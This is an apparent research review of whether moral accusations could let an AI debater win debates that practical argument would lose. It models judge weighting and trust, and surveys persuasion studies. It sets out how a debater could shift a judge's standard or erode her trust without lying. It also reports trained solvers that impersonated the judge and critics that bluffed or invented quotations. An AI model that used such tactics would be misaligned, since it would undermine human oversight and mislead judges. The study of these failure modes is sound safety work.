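The reported effect was small (f² = 0.03). Whether an essay suited its reader explained about 3% as much variation in final attitudes as the model left unexplained. A later attempt to repeat the first study found no effect of matching essays to people, but it had only 46 usable participants when its plan called for 262, so it is weak evidence either way.

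Suppose one councillor accuses another of abandoning the night cleaners, and the second wants to reply with ridership figures. If the matching effect holds for bus lines, residents who see the line as a question of cost should find the figures at least as persuasive as a moral reply. Residents who see it as a question of right and wrong should find them less persuasive, which fits Ryan's findings on how citizens respond to such arguments.

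To reach those residents, the councillor could answer in moral terms. She might say that the money for near-empty buses could pay for a shuttle to the hospital door, and that the real neglect is leaving cleaners to walk the last stretch in the dark. The figures would still matter, because they would show how many people the shuttle could serve, but she would be using them to support a claim about what the city owes its workers.

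If moral messages raise moral conviction whichever side they support, the councillor's moral reply may win some residents over but leave them less willing to accept three nights a week. After two moral speeches, the middle option could be less popular than after one. So a councillor who wants a compromise, and not just a majority, has a reason to use figures even with people who would find a moral reply more convincing.

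Combining moral and practical arguments doesn't always overcome resistance. In Luttrell's final experiment, the essay against recycling used both, and people who believed their attitude was moral still resisted it more than the other participants did.

Figures can still be useful after someone has moralized a question. The moral messages about surveillance and hiring raised moral conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, so most people who weighed costs before such a message probably still do afterwards. The practical messages also persuaded people whose average moral conviction was already above the midpoint.

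Practical messages also lowered moral conviction, so figures might undo part of the effect of a moral attack. The experiments didn't test this, because no participant read a moral message and then a practical one, and both kinds argued for the same side. The councillor's figures would come after the moral attack and support the opposite conclusion, so residents might ignore them or take them as proof that she cares only about money.

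### Speaking to the audience's own values

Moral reframing also uses moral language, but it is a different strategy. The speaker usually takes a question that people already see in moral terms and argues for her position from the audience's values, which she may not share.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed the idea. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they presented pollution as a contamination of something pure, which usually appeals more to conservatives than arguments about harm do. Conservatives who read this version became about as favourable to protecting the environment as liberals. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) reports six studies on issues such as same-sex marriage, universal health care and military spending. For instance, one appeal to conservatives described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. The reframed appeals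 seemed to work because they made the position look more compatible with the audience's values.

A councillor whose colleague cares more about loyalty than about harm could reframe her case for the outer line around loyalty. She might say that the cleaners keep the city running at night, and that a city should stand by its own people. This may persuade him, whereas accusing him of abandoning people would have made him defend himself.

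The evidence for reframing is mixed. Kodapanakkal and colleagues originally designed their first experiment to test a version of it. They expected the liberty message to work best on people who cared most about liberty, and the harm message on people who cared most about harm, but found no sign of this among more than two thousand participants. In two other experiments, appeals to the values of liberals or conservatives reliably strengthened attitudes that people already held, but only one experiment gave even partial evidence that these appeals changed anyone's mind.

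Reframed messages may also work because of who seems to have written them, which has little to do with values. When conservatives read an appeal to purity or patriotism, they may assume that another conservative wrote it, and people trust their own side more. In an experiment on a carbon tax, researchers changed only the apparent source of the message, and support for the tax shifted. In another experiment, messages that used conservative values but openly came from a liberal source rarely moved conservatives.

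A speaker who appeals to an opponent's values may lose some of her allies. Dolan (2026), in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, reports an experiment in which liberals were less willing to share a message for a cause they supported if it relied on values associated with conservatives.

Reframing can persuade without insulting anyone, but a reframed argument is still a moral argument. Kodapanakkal and colleagues warn that even when it persuades people, it could raise moral conviction and discourage compromise just as an accusing argument does. Their experiments do not test this for reframing itself, because their moral messages did not work better on people with matching values.

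### How large and how lasting?

*Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments on moral appeals, finds no general advantage for moral arguments. In several studies, nonmoral appeals were at least as persuasive, especially on issues with little moral relevance. Some moral appeals reduced engagement among people who knew little about the issue or whose ideology conflicted with the message. These findings are consistent with the matching effect and with the videos about meat, which did not persuade most viewers.

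A debater who picks the moral frame expecting it always to persuade better is therefore likely to be disappointed. It more dependably strengthens the commitment of people who already agree or whom it wins over, though the effect of one message is modest. Kodapanakkal and colleagues call their effects on de-moralization and compromise small, though similar to those in other recent research on persuasion, and suggest that repeated messages might have larger ones. They also caution that people may think about software used in hiring less often than about abortion or immigration. Views on those two issues could be harder to shift in either direction.

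Almost nothing is known about how long the effects last. In the first two experiments, the week's gap came before the persuasive message, and participants answered the final questions in the same session in which they read it. Luttrell's students also read the opposing essay soon after receiving their label. A conviction formed in three minutes of reading could fade by the next day. Luttrell and Togans cite studies in which people with more moralized attitudes yielded less to persuasive arguments, which might suggest that a new conviction would also resist change, but many of those people had held their convictions for years.

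This is a serious gap for politics, because a campaign needs its effects to last until people vote. It should matter less for the judge of an AI debate, who would give her verdict soon after the last argument. This reasoning extends findings from survey participants to judges, who may not be affected by a moral frame at all. If they are, the effect would only have to last a few minutes.

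## How could moralizing win an AI debate that practical argument would lose?

A debater could win by moralizing if it changed how the judge weighs the options or made her doubt an opponent whose figures she needs. It could do either without saying anything false, and AI debate mainly protects the judge against false statements. The night-bus dispute can show where a judging rule is weak, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how often moralizing would sway real judges.

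### What refutation can catch

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, a debater facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because the opponent could easily win by refuting a lie.

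In one of their examples, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of objections until a debater has no answer left, so she doesn't have to consider everything that could be said about the two places. Because each debater has picked its strongest objection, that line is good evidence about how the others would have gone.

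The mathematical version treats the judge as a procedure H that takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if it can find a statement x such that H(q, x, y) is yes for every reply y. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough turns and perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class includes problems thought to be far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

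The proof takes H as given. Perfect debaters arrive at the answer H endorses, whatever standard H applies. But a human judge's standard may shift while she listens, and a statement that shifts it is one possible x. It wins if no reply shifts her standard back. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and neither does the claim about lies if x contains no lie.

Suppose one debater in the night-bus dispute argues for cutting the outer lines and the other for keeping them. The first can correct a false ridership count, but it can't use a factual correction like that to answer the charge that closing the lines would wrong the people who use them.

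Irving and colleagues remark that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also ask whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of choosing between two immigration policies, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

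The word "lie" doesn't quite fit here. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a debater lies only if it believes that what it defends is false. If an AI system can have beliefs about bus lines at all, it might sincerely believe that keeping them is a duty, and its argument could change the judge's standard just as much as if it were lying.

Moral charges also differ from obfuscated arguments, a better-known problem for debate that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes. An obfuscated argument contains a false step, but the opponent can only guess where it is. Being better at finding errors might not help an opponent answer a moral charge, because the charge may not contain any.

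A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how a debater can mislead with true information. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. Neither debater could misreport a pixel. When the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The dishonest debater still won the other 11.1% of debates, mostly by falsely claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this pattern. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space that would rule out an 8.

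A judge of the night bus debate could have a similar blind spot if her rules let debaters correct facts but not challenge the standard she applied.

### When the judge changes her standard

To see how far the standard would have to shift, we can give each timetable a hypothetical score for its practical benefits. Cutting the outer lines gets 70, the mixed plan 65 and keeping every line 50. We assume these scores already include the harm to passengers who would lose their bus, so a pragmatic judge would choose to cut the outer lines.

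The keep debater now argues that cutting the lines is wrong, whatever its benefits. Let this charge be worth 100 points against an option that commits the wrong in full, and let the judge give it a weight m between 0 and 1. Each option then scores

(1 − m) × benefit − 100 × m × violation

where the violation is 1 for cutting, 0.5 for the mixed plan and 0 for keeping every line.

If the judge can choose only between cutting and keeping the lines, cutting scores 70 − 170m and keeping scores 50 − 50m. The scores are equal when m is about 0.167, and above that she chooses to keep the lines. At that point she still gives five sixths of the weight to practical benefits, and she hasn't changed her mind about any of them.

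A moral charge is most likely to decide a debate that was already close. If one option leads by g points and involves the full violation, the verdict flips at m = g / (g + 100), so increasing the lead from 20 points to 60 would raise the threshold from 0.167 to 0.375.

The mixed plan complicates this. The last column of the table gives the plan's score if the judge considers any cut a full violation.

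| Weight m | Cut | Mixed | Keep | Mixed, as a full violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| 0.10 | 53 | 53.5 | 45 | 48.5 |
| 0.20 | 36 | 42 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.30 | 19 | 30.5 | 35 | 15.5 |

When the mixed plan counts as half a violation, it is the best option for any weight from 0.091 to 0.231. With a moderate amount of moral concern, this judge chooses a compromise that she would have rejected on practical grounds alone. Moral concern rules out the compromise only if she also adopts the kind of rule Ryan describes, under which stranding people on some nights is as forbidden as stranding them every night. The mixed plan then carries the same penalty as cutting and brings fewer benefits, so it never comes first, and her choice switches directly from cutting to keeping at a weight of 0.167.

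A debate between two answers can also exclude the option the judge likes best. At a weight of 0.20, she would choose the mixed plan from a full list, but if she can choose only between cutting and keeping, she picks keeping, by 40 to 36. In the original proposal for AI debate, debaters choose their own answers, so one of them could defend the mixed plan, but some later experiments assign the sides.

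A verdict for keeping the lines could still be right. Closing them might wrong people in some way that the benefit scores miss, and a judge who gives the moral charge a weight of 0 would then leave out something that matters. But if the charge only restates the harm to passengers in stronger words, a judge who gives it a weight above 0 counts that harm twice.

Nobody has measured m in a debate judge. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral messages strengthened moral conviction among survey participants, but their standard deviations can't be converted into weights.

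### When the judge stops trusting the figures

Moralizing could also work on a judge who never stops comparing consequences. She can't ride the buses every night, so her estimate of what cutting would achieve depends on the cut debater's figures. Say that cutting is 20 points better than keeping if those figures are right and 10 points worse if they are wrong. If t is the probability she gives to their being right, the expected advantage of cutting is

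20t − 10(1 − t) = 30t − 10

This is positive only when t is above one third. If the keep debater convinces her that only someone callous would propose the cut, she may suspect that a callous debater would also slant its numbers. Once her trust falls below a third, she decides to keep the lines. She has given the moral charge no weight, so m is still 0, and she would say she was being cautious about doubtful evidence.

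Smaller shifts in weight (m) and trust (t) can together change the verdict. Cutting wins only if (1 − m)(30t − 10) is greater than 100m. A judge who fully trusts the figures changes her verdict when the weight reaches 0.167, but one whose trust has dropped to two thirds changes it at 0.091.

Research on people suggests that attacks on character can affect belief in this way. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 students about unfamiliar scientific claims, some of which came with a criticism of the research or the researcher. Pointing out a flaw in the research lowered agreement with the claim by 0.63 points on a six-point scale. Saying that the scientist had fabricated data in an earlier paper lowered it by 0.79 points, and saying that he had a financial conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59. Neither effect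 differed reliably from that of the research flaw. Calling the scientist sloppy, or saying his degree came from a university with low standards, had little or no effect.

The students may have been reasonable, because someone who has invented data once may well do it again, and the questionnaire presented the misconduct as the finding of an official investigation. A debater who favours a cheaper timetable has done nothing comparable. The experiment shows that doubts about integrity can be as damaging as doubts about evidence, but it doesn't show that people start to doubt someone's integrity because of their position on buses.

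A judge might also discount the figures without suspecting any dishonesty. Stellar and Willer (2018) found in *Unethical and Inept?* that people use information about someone's morality to judge their competence, even though they believe the two are unrelated. A judge who found a debater heartless might therefore also think them less able to count passengers accurately.

The accuser may also gain trust. In *Building trust by tearing others down*, Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018) put students in groups with two actors. One actor openly exaggerated everyone's scores on a task, which earned the whole group more money. In half of the sessions, the other actor told him this was unethical. The 99 students in the analysis trusted the accuser more than an actor who had stayed silent (5.31 against 4.72 on a seven-point scale) and sent him more money in an investment game ($1.51 against $1.19). They trusted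 the cheat less when someone accused him (3.20 against 3.77), although they had watched him cheat in both cases. The accusation did not significantly change how much money they sent him.

So the accusation changed how much people trusted both actors, although it gave them no new information. In another of Kennedy and Schweitzer's experiments, people trusted someone who called a colleague's proposals unethical slightly more than someone who merely stated the same moral principle (5.65 against 5.35). A debate judge could also respond more strongly to an accusation than to the moral claim behind it. This inference is based on how people judge other people, and the judge might apply different standards to two AI systems.

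The judge is safer if she can check the figures against the ridership records herself, because then she doesn't need to decide whether the debater citing them is a good person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped AI judges only if the critic was better than the judge at assessing answers and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify, not as testimony to summarize.

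### How training could reward the move

Developers can end up with a manipulative debater without intending to. They can train debaters by having them argue many times, asking a judge to pick the winners, and adjusting the system to produce more arguments like the winning ones. If the keep debater won 20% of its debates when it used practical arguments and 30% when it used moral ones, training would favour the moral arguments. This would happen whether the extra wins came from better reasons or from a shift in the judge's standard, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

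Some evidence suggests that rewarding persuasive arguments can have this kind of effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma and compared them in pairs for the quality of the argument, and the researchers rewarded it for the answers it preferred. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, words of obligation such as "must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of one after adjusting for answer length. Concessions such as "though" and "even if" became rarer. Words of obligation were more strongly associated with reward than any other feature the researchers tracked.

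Training made the model's verdicts more consistent but did not make it better at moral judgement. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous cases, its verdict changed 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. Its preferences between arguments were similar to people's. Before training, when it preferred the same argument whichever came first, its choice matched human ratings 78.5% of the time.

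The study can't show that training would lead a debater to moralize a practical dispute, such as one over a bus timetable, because every question in the tournament was already a moral dilemma and there was no opponent to object. The researchers had used a logic program to make sure that no course of action could satisfy both duties, so the model had no compromise to reject. Tentative words such as "may" and "might" also became more common, so the answers did not simply turn dogmatic. The study does show that a reward for good argument can favour the language of obligation without improving the judgement behind it.

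An opponent may restrain such tendencies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. When the researchers also trained the model to criticize the solutions, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. This is good evidence that debate training doesn't have to produce manipulation.

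The same experiments show, though, that developers' instructions may have little effect compared with the reward. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution, and both groups learned the same nitpicking. When they weakened the judge, critics bluffed and invented quotations. Solvers that had a final turn to reply used capital letters and accused the critic. Despite these tactics, the extra turn made the weakened judge more reliable.

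Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They set limits of up to 150 words because critics with no limit won almost every debate by writing at length. A word limit would do much less against a moral charge, which takes only a sentence to make and may take several paragraphs to answer. They also expect that judges may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion in debates about values, which lack the objective answers that mathematics has.

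Debaters could still have an incentive to moralize if the judge were an AI. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, so that it can judge most debates and save human time. If the human judges had responded to moral charges, the model would probably learn to do the same, and debaters would then train against it repeatedly.

### Answering with figures, with ethics or with an accusation

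The cut debater's most obvious reply is to improve its practical case. At a weight m, cutting beats keeping only if its benefits are greater than

50 + 100m / (1 − m)

At a weight of 0.20, the cut debater has to show that cutting is worth more than 75 points instead of 70, which it might manage with a better forecast. At 0.30 it has to show about 93 points, and at 0.50 it has to show 150, three times the benefit of keeping every line. Practical figures can therefore overcome a mild moral reaction, but they soon become useless against a strong one.

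Figures have more effect when they address the moral charge. If the debater who favors the cuts can show that a hospital shuttle already carries half of the night workers, the judge might decide that cutting the lines is only half the violation she had thought. Cutting would then win at any weight up to 0.286. She can check whether the shuttle exists, so claims in this part of the dispute can be refuted in the ordinary way. This reply may also persuade her more than a practical one, because people who hold a view on moral grounds tend to respond more to moral arguments.

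Exposing an error elsewhere in the keep debater's case may not be enough. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, which keeps debates short. But they worry that if a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, the judge may go on believing the first even after the opponent shows that the second is misleading. In the night-bus debate, the judge might accept that the keep debater had inflated the ridership figure and still feel that closing the line was wrong. She might be right to feel that way, because the moral objection never depended on the figure.

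The debater who favours cutting can also argue that keeping the lines wrongs other people, such as those who pay for a crowded service in the centre and wait for it in the cold. If the judge thinks the two wrongs are equally serious, the penalties cancel and cutting wins again at any weight below 1.

Replying to the moral charge can backfire, however, because it can strengthen the judge's impression that morality should decide the matter. At a weight of 0.15, cutting still wins by 44.5 to 42.5 if the cut debater ignores the charge. If it replies, it might persuade the judge that the wrong is only half as serious as its opponent claims, but raise the weight she gives morality to 0.30 in the process. Keeping would then win by 35 to 34.

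If all three timetables are available, such an exchange may hurt the compromise most. The mixed plan strands some passengers and leaves some crowds waiting, so a judge who treats any amount of either as a full violation penalizes it twice and each of the other options once. The mixed plan then comes last at any weight above about 0.13, although its practical benefits are only five points below those of the best option.

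To regain trust, the cut debater might instead accuse its opponent of trying to manipulate the judge. Accusers gained trust in Kennedy and Schweitzer's experiments, but participants there saw only one person accuse the other. A judge who hears both debaters accuse each other might trust neither.

That outcome would favour the keep debater. The case for cutting depends on the judge believing its figures, and it fails when her trust drops below a third. The keep debater is asking her to leave the timetable alone, so it needs less of her trust. It could still win if she came to distrust both debaters equally. If the moralizing debater were instead proposing a change based on its own figures, her distrust of both sides would hurt it.

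The order of speaking matters too, because the opponent can't answer an accusation made in the last turn, which is when Kenton and colleagues saw their solvers become accusatory. A counter-accusation can also be unfair. If a debater calls every moral objection manipulation, the judge has an excuse to ignore the sound ones.

### When the move should backfire

A moral accusation is risky when the judge can check the facts behind it. In another of Kennedy and Schweitzer's experiments, participants heard a speaker call someone's business proposals unethical before seeing the proposals themselves. When the proposals turned out to be harmless, participants trusted the accuser less than a speaker who had made no comment (3.58 against 4.11, counting everyone who took part). When the proposals were unethical, they trusted the accuser more (4.78 against 4.39). A keep debater that accused its opponent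 of hiding the effect on hospital staff would face the same risk if the opponent had mentioned that effect in its opening statement.

Hypocrisy seems to be less dangerous. In a further experiment with 191 participants, an accuser who had himself recommended exploiting a legal loophole neither gained nor lost trust by calling a colleague's plan unethical. The difference between him and an accuser who had made no such recommendation narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .056). A debate judge may be less forgiving if the opponent points out the hypocrisy, which nobody did in the experiment.

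The charge can also hurt the keep debater, which gains from a higher moral weight only while the judge believes that cutting is the greater wrong. If the cut debater shows that the night lines are funded with money taken from a daytime service for disabled passengers, the judge may decide that keeping them is worse. The keep debater's success in making her care about right and wrong would then help the cut debater.

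A judge may also resent obvious pressure, as some people who watched videos about meat perhaps did. Emotion also doesn't always make people reason worse. Irving and colleagues cite a study in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. They considered the result somewhat counterintuitive, and the study concerned logical reasoning, so it gives only slight reason to think an angry judge would examine a moral charge more carefully.

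A debater that is already losing may moralize even when doing so will probably backfire. If it has one chance in ten of winning on practical grounds, it gains from a moral accusation that convinces one judge in five and repels the rest, because a heavy defeat is no worse for it than a narrow one. Irving and colleagues note that Go players who are behind start risky fights for the same reason, and that misleading statements could serve this purpose in a debate. They suggest having the judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner. Judges repelled by the accusation could then lower the debater's score for it, though they would have to decide how badly it lost as well as whether it lost.

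## What have experiments with AI debaters and judges shown so far?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some judges of an AI debate hear one side argue in moral terms while others hear it make the same case in practical terms, so it is unknown whether moralizing wins AI debates. The available evidence is indirect and comes from debates about disputed facts, studies of AI persuasion without an opponent, and tests of how easily wording shifts a language model's verdict.

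### Debates about disputed facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that early experiments on AI debate ignored what the judge already believed. In one from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked non-experts to judge debates about a difficult text, and the judges' accuracy reached 88%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied weak language models as judges of stronger ones. Researchers have since begun to recruit judges who already have a view and to train debaters against a judge, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics problems in 2026.

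Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans to act as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They had to decide whether claims about the disease were true, such as claims about how well cloth masks work. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. In the debates, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was correct about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

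| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. In consultancies, the lone adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, mostly by talking them out of correct answers. These judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptical judges, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance (p = .2).

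Debate was still less likely to correct judges who felt sure of a wrong answer. Judges who began with little confidence in their wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for those who began very confident. Confidence isn't the same as moral conviction, though.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how AI debaters argue when nobody tells them to moralize. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both detected conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates and a strategy labelled "harm" in only 3% to 5%. Stories and appeals to empathy were rare. This is mildly reassuring, but the questions were about facts, and the debaters had reference sources to cite. A debater arguing about night buses would have fewer decisive facts and more reason to talk about who gets hurt.

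However, lone advisers used the "harm" strategy about twice as often when defending a false answer as when defending a true one (6% against 3% with sceptical judges, and 10% against 5% with mainstream ones). Each figure is based on about 110 consultancies, so the gaps amount to a few sessions and may be due to chance. They are consistent with advisers talking about harm when they are short of evidence.

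### Do facts or moral appeals persuade?

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that moral language is not an easy way to win people over. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was just to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described particular strategies, such as providing lots of facts or telling stories. One of these strategies was moral reframing, which means appealing to the listener's own values.

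Models given the information instruction shifted opinions by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing shifted opinions 0.78 points less than the basic instruction. The table shows the results of the last experiment, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

| Instruction | Persuasion compared with the basic instruction (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
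|---|---|---|
| Provide information | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Basic | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | -0.80 | 6.9 |
| Say that others agree | -0.91 | 12.0 |
| Moral reframing | -1.82 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue | -3.47 | 2.4 |

Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Across the three experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The exception was models instructed to say that others agree, which made many claims but were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction.

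The models that used moral reframing also made fewer than half as many claims as those with the basic instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moral language. Roughly estimated at 0.3 points per claim, the two missing claims would account for about 0.7 of the 1.82 points that moral reframing lost. The remaining loss suggests that the moral appeal was itself a poor strategy, or that it displaced something useful.

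But moral reframing doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and a speech that does might have a different effect. The experiments also measured only agreement with a policy, so they can't show whether moral reframing made people less willing to compromise.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of rewarding persuasion. They trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 factual claims per conversation. The increase in factual claims does not rule out that rewarding persuasion encourages moralizing. The model chose only among replies that followed the same instruction, so it could not have replaced a factual strategy with a moral one. The researchers also counted factual claims, and a conversation can gain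 both facts and moral charges.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models and much tougher competition. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

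Speed and volume seem to explain the AI's advantage. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval -1.7 to +1.6). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. That figure describes group averages, so it doesn't show how well the number of claims predicts a single listener's response.

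The human persuaders who relied on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts. Sounding more certain didn't explain the AI systems' lead either. They used fewer words of emphasis than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for this did not shrink their lead. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by contrast, models expressed more conviction than their human rivals, which probably helped them. Emotional content had no significant effect on persuasion in that study.

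These results don't rule out a moral strategy that works. In the 2026 experiments on political opinions, every AI followed the information strategy because it had done best in 2025, so there was no moralizing AI to compare it with. There was also no opponent to argue back. If facts persuade, an opponent should be able to weaken their effect by exposing false claims, as debate is meant to do. It would have many to expose, since telling the later version of GPT-4o to use the information strategy in the 2025 experiments cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In 2026, listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. But an opponent with a word limit could hardly answer 37 claims, so a debater might win through the number of its claims without needing to moralize.

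In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not protect a debate judge, because she gives her verdict straight away.

### Emotion and moral wording in arguments

Moral charges usually carry emotion, and researchers have varied emotion more carefully than moral language. The 2025 study *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* changed how emotional arguments were while keeping their meaning the same. In more than half of the cases, this did not change how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion helped the argument more often than it hurt it. Language models responded in broadly the same way but were poor at matching individual human judgements.

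Emotional wording probably gives a small advantage on average when the content is equal, which may be enough to decide a close debate. But emotional wording and moral accusation can each occur without the other.

According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farre found in 2024 that arguments written by language models used more moral language than arguments written by people. The models he studied are now old, and the finding doesn't show how much moral language a model would use against an opponent who could object.

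*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) links language about harm to a model's own judgements. Language models discussed moral dilemmas alone, in pairs or in groups of three, and rated how acceptable an action was. Ratings tended to be lower when arguments focused more on harm, with correlations of -0.19 for models working alone and -0.16 for both pairs and groups of three. These correlations are weak and account for about 3% of the variation. The disapproval may also come first, because a model that already disapproves of an action has more reason to write about the harm it does.

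### When the judge is a language model

An AI judge might be harder to move with an emotional appeal than a person. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models act as jurors in controversial American criminal cases. Wu kept the facts of each case fixed and varied the defendant's statement to the court, including how emotional it was. Across 432,000 decisions, emotional appeals could hurt the defendant, because jurors might take them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The political ideology Wu assigned to a juror also strongly affected how severe its verdict was.

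However, the models might be less suspicious of a debater who pleads on behalf of night cleaners than of a defendant, who has an obvious interest in seeming upset.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasive replies with people's. Models gave less weight than people to emotional engagement and more to signs that the writer was credible. If this carries over to debates, an AI judge might be less likely than a human to stop weighing consequences after a moving speech, but more likely to stop trusting a debater's figures after an attack on that debater's integrity. The study looked at writers who presented themselves as credible, so the point about attacks is a guess.

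Language models are nevertheless easy to sway in other ways, even on openly moral questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the conflict in each story the same but varied how the narrator told it and how the researchers asked for a verdict. Changing how they asked, for example whether the model had to give its verdict before its explanation, flipped more verdicts than changing how the story was told. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that asking whether someone "should" or "should not" act could change the position a model appeared to take on a dilemma. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), social framing alone shifted models' moral judgements, including in harmful directions.

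These results make it plausible that a moral frame could sway an AI judge, but they don't establish it. All three studies asked models about moral dilemmas, where the question is about right and wrong from the start. In the night bus dispute, the danger is that a judge starts out comparing timetables and ends up judging right and wrong instead. The studies also show that if a judge changed its verdict after a moral speech, the change would be hard to interpret, because a harmless rewording might have changed the verdict too.

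Newer AI judges still change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave AI judges twelve tests of bias and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The median for five judges from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 9.7 per hundred, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests did not cover moral wording, but they suggest how often to expect an AI judge to change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed.

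Researchers can't simply substitute AI judges for human ones either. When Rahman and colleagues showed GPT-4o debates that people had judged, it was right about as often as the human judges (69.8% against 70.1%) but reached the same verdict as them only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies whose mistakes were independent would agree about 58% of the time, so GPT-4o's mistakes overlapped with people's only partly. Giving AI judges the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs raised their accuracy to 78.5%, at least when the debaters knew those details, but did not make them agree with people more often. So a moral frame that fails to sway an AI judge could still sway a person, or the reverse.

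### The missing experiment

In an experiment on moralizing, researchers would need to write a list of facts for each practical dispute and require both debaters to use it. A few dozen disputes would be better than one, since people's feelings about a single topic, such as buses, may affect the results. Some disputes should resemble the choice between ticket machines, which hardly anyone sees in moral terms.

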